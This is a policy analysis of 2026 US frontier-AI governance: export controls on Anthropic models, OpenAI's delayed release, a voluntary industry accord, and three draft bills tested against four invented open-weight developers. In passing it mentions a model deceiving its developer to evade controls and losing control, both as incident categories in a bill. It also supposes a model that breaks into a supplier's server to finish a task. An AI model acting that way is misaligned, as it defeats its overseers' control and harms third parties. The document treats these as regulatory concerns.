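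The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to prevent exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown doubts that these powers are broad enough to support the letter. The rules on military intelligence name particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered the whole world. Commerce had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators think Commerce lacks that power now.

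One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce relaxed the controls on June 26, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could supply that model to a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

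Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days. He cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, in a post carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. Lutnick also said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard is too vague for another developer to test its own model against. The customer's lawsuit might have clarified the law, but the court may never rule on it now that the letter has been withdrawn.

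### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had already shown the government what the model could do. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. In its announcement, OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

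Axios reported that the administration gave the wider launch the "green light" on July 8. OpenAI had waited 12 days, although no law or letter required it to.

The framework for later releases was due by August 1. The administration reportedly completed it early that month but didn't publish it, and several senators have written to ask what it contains. Developers face a classified test under an unpublished procedure. The June order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company that talks to the government regularly can probably find out what officials concluded, but a university consortium or a group like EleutherAI would have more trouble.

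CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has also become a less useful source of guidance. It is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This hurts open developers more than closed ones. Earlier in the year, anyone could read how the center rated GLM-5.2's hacking abilities, and a developer could use that rating to guess how officials would judge a similar model.

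### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text left open the possibility of turning the promises into law later.

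In a social media post on October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The name reflects his attempt, in an order signed on the day of the accord, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

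The legal basis of the SI Force is unclear, since no statute or published executive order appears to establish it. The order of September 29 dealt with terminology. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump hadn't said what powers the group would have. A president can have officials meet and coordinate without a statute, but such a group can't impose duties on companies unless a law gives the president or an agency that power. Its members still have the powers of their regular jobs. The FTC, for instance, can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that broke a safety promise it had made publicly.

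The SI Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work. If the period runs from that day, it ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and control of models. The group also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

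The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed on dates with the SI Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the schedule:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

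The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the promises requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. They resemble California's disclosure law more than a license, except that companies have no legal duty to keep them.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress makes the most detailed case that the government now licenses models in practice. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says OpenAI's consent to a limited preview was voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

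The administration doesn't seem to have answered this charge directly. It generally maintains that companies cooperate by choice. The June order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Trump has praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, also thinks self-regulation can be effective, but writes in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations) that safety and public trust will require collaboration with the government and others.

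Although the accord is voluntary, for 18 days Anthropic was required to have a government license to offer two models to foreigners. In practice, this requirement kept the models from Americans too. OpenAI's preview is the clearest case of de facto licensing, because the company waited for approval that no law required.

OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and OpenAI reportedly supported the June order, so the company may have been fairly willing to cooperate. But Altman's disappointment suggests that it wouldn't have chosen a limited launch on its own. If a company refused such a request and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence for the administration's side.

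The evidence is weaker for the Center's description of the export controls as punishment for companies that don't comply with the administration's requests. The framework didn't exist yet on June 12, so the government can't have been punishing Anthropic for staying out of it, and Mayer Brown's account points to a specific security warning. Just Security mentions a suspicion that the government singled out Anthropic because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Without the letter and the evidence behind it, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way.

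The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It mainly objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. A president could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the current arrangement has no published rule against them. The Center wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

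Informal approval is fast. OpenAI waited 12 days and Anthropic 18, while a federal agency can need seven or eight months of review and public comment to change a rule. But a company that agrees to a request receives no formal decision it could challenge in court. It also learns little about how to get its next model approved, and other developers learn even less.

### Asking an open developer to wait

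It's unclear whether officials have asked any open-weight developer to postpone a release. The public knows about OpenAI's preview because the company announced it, but a developer that quietly agreed to publish its weights later might just seem to be running late. Of the accord's signatories, Meta and OpenAI have published weights. Amazon, which makes the best American open model, didn't sign.

The question will become more pressing if open models keep following closed ones. In July, the British AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. At that gap, they would match April's Mythos Preview model between August and November 2026. That isn't certain, and the NSA's threshold for a covered model is secret, but an American developer of open models could soon have a model like the one that prompted the June order.

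Such a developer could follow most of the process OpenAI did. It could give officials access for 30 days and then offer the model to selected partners through an API, much as Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Giving partners the weights would be riskier because they could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did within a week. A volunteer project would need to borrow servers to host the preview, unlike a company such as Amazon that has its own.

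The wait would matter more for American open models than for closed ones, because the open models already trail Chinese competitors. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Ergo had spent 30 days with the government and another 12 in a limited preview, and none of this time overlapped with work Amazon had to do anyway, it would have been 219 days behind. Its gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro would have grown from 84 days to 126, because Moonshot has no comparable reason to wait for the US government.

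A preview wouldn't catch every problem, either. Anthropic's models were already in use when someone reported a way around their safeguards, and the company switched the models off within hours of the government's letter. The developer of an open model couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Officials therefore have good reason to insist on longer testing before an open release, or to ask the developer not to publish the model at all.

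### Export controls on published weights

If the developer refused, Commerce might send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Once the developer had published the model, the letter would probably have no legal force, because the export regulations generally exempt published technology.

The law is less clear before the weights are published. They are still a private file, and Commerce could argue that sending them to foreigners requires a license. The developer could reply that the regulations leave people free to publish, and that unpublished material would never become public if Commerce could block it at this stage. The developer could also raise the free speech arguments from the encryption cases. The Anthropic letter did not settle this, because it concerned models that customers used over the internet.

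If a court upheld a letter that broad, developers could comply only by keeping their weights private, so the letter would amount to a ban on open release. Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, even though its users have accounts. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face has no way to separate them, and an American who downloaded the files could pass them on to anyone.

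Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary export control listing the technical features of a model that concern the department. This would help open developers even if they disliked the criteria, because they could test a model against them before deciding whether to publish. But export controls restrict transfers to other countries and to foreigners, so they would give officials little power over Chinese weights that Americans download.

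### Whether users switched to open models

The June restrictions gave businesses a reason to prefer open models. Companies that had built products on Fable lost access overnight, and at least one customer sued. Nobody could have disabled a copy of GLM-5.2 running on a company's own computers. If Gomes is right that restrictions drive people toward foreign and privately run models, there should be a noticeable shift toward them.

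It is unclear whether the 18 days led users to switch to open models or Chinese APIs. Researchers could compare downloads of open models and traffic to Chinese APIs before, during and after that period. They would have to allow for people who switched to another closed model, and for Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July, which would have attracted users anyway. Download counts alone could also exaggerate the shift, because a company might have downloaded an open model as a backup without using it much. Researchers would therefore need data on actual use, which is hard to get for models that run on private machines.

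## Assessing a bill: three US proposals applied to four developers

Three proposals in Congress would replace the informal approvals of summer 2026 with written law. Their sponsors all want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but they disagree about who should test it and whether the developer must wait for an answer. The choices drafters face can be reduced to seven questions, which apply to these proposals and to later ones.

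### Seven questions for any bill

1. What triggers the law: compute, tested ability, training cost or the developer's size? Can a developer tell before training whether it will apply?
2. Who has to comply? A law for "companies" may miss volunteers, while a law for anyone who releases a model may reach a student who uploads a fine-tuned copy.
3. What needs permission: training, internal use or release? If officials can only block a model, how long do they have, and must the developer wait?
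4. Which conditions can nobody meet once the weights are public? Does the law limit duties such as monitoring users or shutting a model down to copies the developer controls?
5. Who answers for derivative models, and does the original training count toward the threshold?
6. Do open models get an exemption or a separate test, and does it still apply at the frontier?
7. Who can appeal, and how soon must the agency decide?

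A single sentence about shutting models down can make an otherwise sensible bill ban open release, so people who care about open models should look for such sentences first.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress hasn't passed it. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights if officials asked. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill is milder than the licensing framework the two senators published in 2023, because it gives officials no express power to refuse a model that does badly in the tests. An open developer could comply by completing the testing and disclosures before it publishes its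 model. But the Energy Department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could revive the senators' licensing proposal.

### The Senate talks and the three proposals

A year later, senators from both parties tried to write a broader law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10, 2026, that they might introduce it as early as the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. In a September 16 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to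 keep the right to pass stronger laws. The talks stalled that month. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for a law in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three current proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This could matter more for open models than for closed ones, because a company can stop offering a chatbot in one state but can't easily keep a file on Hugging Face out of that state. A developer with federal approval might therefore still have to comply with the strictest state law that covers the release.

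Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would test the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, three months before introducing the bill, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted the law to require them at all companies.

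The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A company waiting for the evaluators to finish would be in much the same position as one waiting for a license, although the draft isn't a licensing law by name.

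SAFE goes further than the other two proposals in two ways. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the testing center now called CAISSI, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, restrict what goes into developing them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

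It is less clear how much danger would justify stopping a model under SAFE. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a November release from Jacobs's office, describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues, who wrote after the draft came out, describe emergency orders and also a broader power to block releases. The difference matters for open-weight models because the danger may come from what somebody does with them a year after release, and an official who can act only on immediate dangers might have to allow that release.

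Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Like MONITOR, it would use independent verification organizations, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. It differs from the July bill of the same name, H.R. 9925, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, whereas the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place. Trahan may have changed other provisions too, so the July numbers are only a rough guide to the new bill.

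| Question | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is permission needed? | Yes, before release | No license, but models must pass government tests before internal use or release | No, but the government can block a model |
| Who does the testing? | Independent organizations | Government evaluators | Independent organizations |
| Are there binding federal standards? | Approval is required | Yes | No |
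| What could an open release fail to meet? | Any duty to monitor or recall the model that comes with approval | Standards that assume control of the model, and halting orders after release | Blocking orders after release |

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights or special rule for derivatives in any of the three proposals. The effect on open models therefore depends on whether the regulator would apply the same conditions to every release or a separate test to open ones.

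SAFE's sponsors promise "due process", and a developer would probably have some right to appeal under the other two proposals too. The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets a person harmed by a federal agency's final decision challenge it in court, and it lets courts order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. But a lawsuit can easily take longer than an open model stays near the frontier, so a deadline for the agency's decision would help most developers more than a right to sue.

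### Four invented developers

The four developers in the table are made up, but their training runs are realistic in size. The costs are based on $1 per 10^18 operations, the price implied by California's SB 1047.

| Developer | Training compute | Cost of training | Yearly revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company publishing frontier weights | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | $6 billion | 4,000 |
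| Small company publishing weaker models | 8 × 10^24 | $8 million | $60 million | 90 |
| University and volunteer consortium | 3 × 10^24 | $3 million | None | 12 paid, 200 volunteers |
| Startup fine-tuning a foreign model | 5 × 10^21, added to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 | $5,000 | $2 million | 8 |

The foreign model is larger than any Chinese open model in the earlier compute estimates. Kimi K3 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a successor would need roughly six times as many to match the foreign model.

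The July FRONTIER bill covered models above 10^26 operations. For illustration, the next table applies that threshold to all three proposals. A different threshold could completely change the results for the small company and the consortium.

| Can it still publish? | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Only with approval | Only after passing government tests | Yes, unless the government blocks it |
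| Small company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consortium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Startup | Yes, if it doesn't need approval for the foreign model | Yes, if the tests apply only to the original developer | Yes, unless the government blocks it |

The cost of complying is unknown. If compliance took three full-time employees, that would be less than 0.1% of the large company's staff, 3% of the small company's, a quarter of the consortium's paid staff, and more than a third of the startup's staff.

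### The large company

Under MONITOR, the large company could train its model without seeking permission. Before posting the weights, it would have to let an independent organization test the model and then wait for approval.

If every approval required the developer to be able to withdraw the model, the company couldn't release the model openly. It would have to sell access through an API or persuade Congress to change the law. If the regulator instead judged an open release by what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards, the company could openly release a model that passed. The current administration's practice doesn't show which rule would apply, since the known cases all involve closed models.

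The delay might hurt the company more than the paperwork. Suppose its model would be the best open model for six months before a competitor overtook it. A three-month review would use up half of that time, and a Chinese competitor wouldn't face one. American rivals with closed models would face the same review, but they could keep selling access to their existing models on the same terms as before.

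SAFE would affect the company earlier, since the evaluators would test the model before employees could use it, even to write code. This might shorten the wait for permission to publish, because the evaluators would already know the model well. Open release would be possible if the standards limited what the model could do after tampering, but not if they required the company to monitor every user.

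The company could obey a limit on how fast its own models improve, but it couldn't hold other developers to that limit once they had downloaded the weights. An official who took SAFE's restrictions on automated research seriously might therefore stop it from publishing a model that was very good at AI research, even if the model was poor at hacking and biology. MONITOR might allow that release, since Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

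SAFE's liability rule could be expensive, but the amount depends on what counts as an unintended action. Suppose a hospital downloads the model and tells it to tidy up a database, and the model breaks into a supplier's server to finish the task. Neither the hospital nor the developer intended this, so the supplier could probably sue the developer. Now suppose a criminal orders the model to break in, which the developer never intended. If only the developer's intention matters, the company may have to pay for crimes committed with copies it can't see or switch off. If the user's intention matters too, the company would be liable mainly for accidents, which would be much easier to insure against.

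FRONTIER sounds friendlier to open models because it would let the company publish unless the government stepped in. But with no federal standards, the company would have less idea what officials might object to, and an order issued after publication couldn't bring the weights back. The company would therefore be wise to ask officials before publishing. If enough developers did so, FRONTIER could become de facto licensing.

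The July bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend or limit models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PRIA, a website that summarizes bills. Anyone who disobeyed an order could have faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. For the large company, $10 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the threat of prison would probably have had more effect. If the revised bill keeps these penalties, it should limit suspension orders to copies the developer controls. Otherwise, executives could be prosecuted for failing to suspend copies they have no way to reach.

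The July bill would also have required annual outside audits and incident reports. It would have licensed the auditors, with approval from an under secretary, but not the models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the Government Accountability Office would have reported every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI companies.

The bill defined four kinds of critical safety incident, and three required no actual harm: unauthorized access to weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. The large company could report any of these that happened before it published the weights. After that, access to the weights could hardly be unauthorized, and the company might never hear of a loss of control on someone else's computer.

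### The small company

The small company used about a twelfth of 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't need to do anything under the assumed threshold. It could publish its weights as it does now.

The small company's revenue wouldn't make it a frontier developer if the revised FRONTIER bill kept the July definitions. PRIA gives two size thresholds for the July bill, $50 million and, for very large firms, $5 billion in revenue. It doesn't make clear whether the first figure also refers to revenue. But *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published by Trahan's office with the July bill, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, which the small company hasn't done.

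The exemption may not last. If the company triples its training compute every year, it will cross 10^26 in about 2.3 years. Hashim and colleagues report that most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the draft immediately, the company would be exempt for less than a year after the main rules took effect.

With a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, the company's next model would almost certainly need approval under MONITOR, because its current run already uses 80% of that amount. A test based on ability could cover the current model too, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how capable a model of about this size can be. The company's best argument would then be that people can already download better Chinese weights. The regulator could consider this only if the law allowed it to look at marginal risk, and it might still refuse approval if the model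 was good at hacking.

Under SAFE, the company would also depend on the number of government evaluators. Epoch AI's forecast implies roughly 57 new models above 10^26 operations a year from 2027 to 2030. If half of them are American and a team of five needs two months to evaluate each, the government would need about five teams, or 25 people, to keep up. If it lowered the threshold without hiring more evaluators, companies would have to wait. The delay would hurt a small company with one important model more than a large one with several products, and the small company would have less influence in Washington.

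### The university and volunteer consortium

The consortium trained its model on a public supercomputer, using about 3% of the assumed threshold. It could publish the model under all three proposals without asking permission.

The nonprofit would have that freedom because of the size of its training run rather than its nonprofit status. The July FRONTIER bill applied to "any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trained a large enough model. Posting a free model online for people in every state would probably count as operating in interstate commerce. Schiff wrote about companies in September, but a drafter can easily extend such a rule to everyone else.

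Most of SAFE would come into force 18 months after Congress passes it, and the protection could become less appropriate in that time. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for 2026, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 32 in 18 months. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach when the law passes would then take about 3 × 10^24, the most the consortium can afford. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, well beyond the consortium's budget.

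If the faster estimate is right, a fixed compute threshold would let the consortium publish a model as capable as those the law was meant to control. Under an ability test, the consortium would need the same permission as the large company.

The consortium would struggle with the ability test. MONITOR would require it to choose an applicant and arrange independent testing, and Schiff's idea of monitors inside companies fits badly with 200 volunteers who work from home. Under SAFE, a university could give evaluators an office and access to the weights, but it might not be able to supervise the people who wrote the code. A university with a large endowment would also be a better target for a liability suit than the volunteers, so it might leave the project.

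FRONTIER would be easier for the consortium, unless the revised bill required regular audits of every covered developer. If it did, the consortium would need money every year for a model it had already given away. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by requiring a full evaluation before publication and then only short reports on incidents the consortium learned about. Yearly audits make more sense for a company that keeps changing a hosted model.

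### The startup

The startup downloads a Chinese model, spends $5,000 to improve its answers about building codes, and wants to publish the result. The startup's training is one part in 24,000 of the original training, but the original already used more than 10^26 operations.

The July FRONTIER definition counted "the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". A literal reading could make the startup's version a frontier model, because the original alone exceeds the threshold. But the startup trained only the modification, which hardly seems substantial, so it probably wouldn't have become a frontier developer. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by saying that a person who makes a small change isn't responsible for the original training run.

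MONITOR raises a harder problem if the Chinese developer never applies for American approval. If the approval duty falls only on the original developer, the startup can publish its version, and so can thousands of other people. A frontier model would then be available nationwide without officials having ruled on it. If the duty falls on whoever releases a model in the United States, the startup would have to apply for approval of a model it didn't train. It could describe its own data, but not the original developer's data or safety measures.

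The startup might try to publish only its changes. Developers often store a fine-tune as a small add-on file that works only with the original weights. A regulator could therefore decide that the file isn't an advanced model, but anyone could still download both files and combine them. Treating the add-on differently from the full fine-tuned model would cause some inconvenience and add almost no safety.

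The result should depend on what the startup has changed. Training on building codes probably leaves the model about as dangerous as before, and blocking the new version would achieve little while the original is available. A fine-tune that makes the same model much better at hacking makes it more dangerous, even if it costs no more. A law could make people responsible for the dangerous abilities they add, although it would be hard to prove that a group did so on purpose, and anonymous developers might ignore the rule.

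Under SAFE, the startup would also worry about lawsuits. If its version of the model broke into another company's computer, the victim might have trouble suing the Chinese developer and sue the startup instead. The startup could argue that the faulty behavior came from the original model, but proving this might bankrupt it. With only eight people, the startup would also struggle to work with a team of government evaluators, who would learn more by testing the original model once for everyone who builds on it. SAFE would suit derivatives better if evaluators published the result for the original model and developers had to report only major changes.

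Under the revised FRONTIER bill, the startup could publish unless the government blocked the model. Officials would have to decide whether a blocking order against the original also covered every derivative. If it did, the startup's product could suddenly become illegal, although people could still download the original from a foreign website. If it didn't, someone could make a trivial change to a blocked model and publish it under another name. Lawmakers could write the order to cover only derivatives that keep the dangerous ability, and give developers a quick way to show that their derivative lacks it.

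### Where the bills stand

Congress hasn't voted on any of the three proposals. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy had released the SAFE AI Act the day before, and it is still a discussion draft. When they published the outline in November, Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, so open developers may be able to get details changed, such as the treatment of derivatives.

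Maloy, a Utah representative, is the only Republican among SAFE's three sponsors. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the only bipartisan proposal of the group. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER bill, but he hasn't formally joined it. The July version had six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the sponsors introduced it on July 23 and the House referred it to two committees the same day.

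Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce their bills again.

Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan. They would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump's June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, so MONITOR may be harder to enact than a bill that only lets the government block dangerous models. But the administration has already delayed models without a licensing law, and it might accept a statute that gave it firmer authority to do so.
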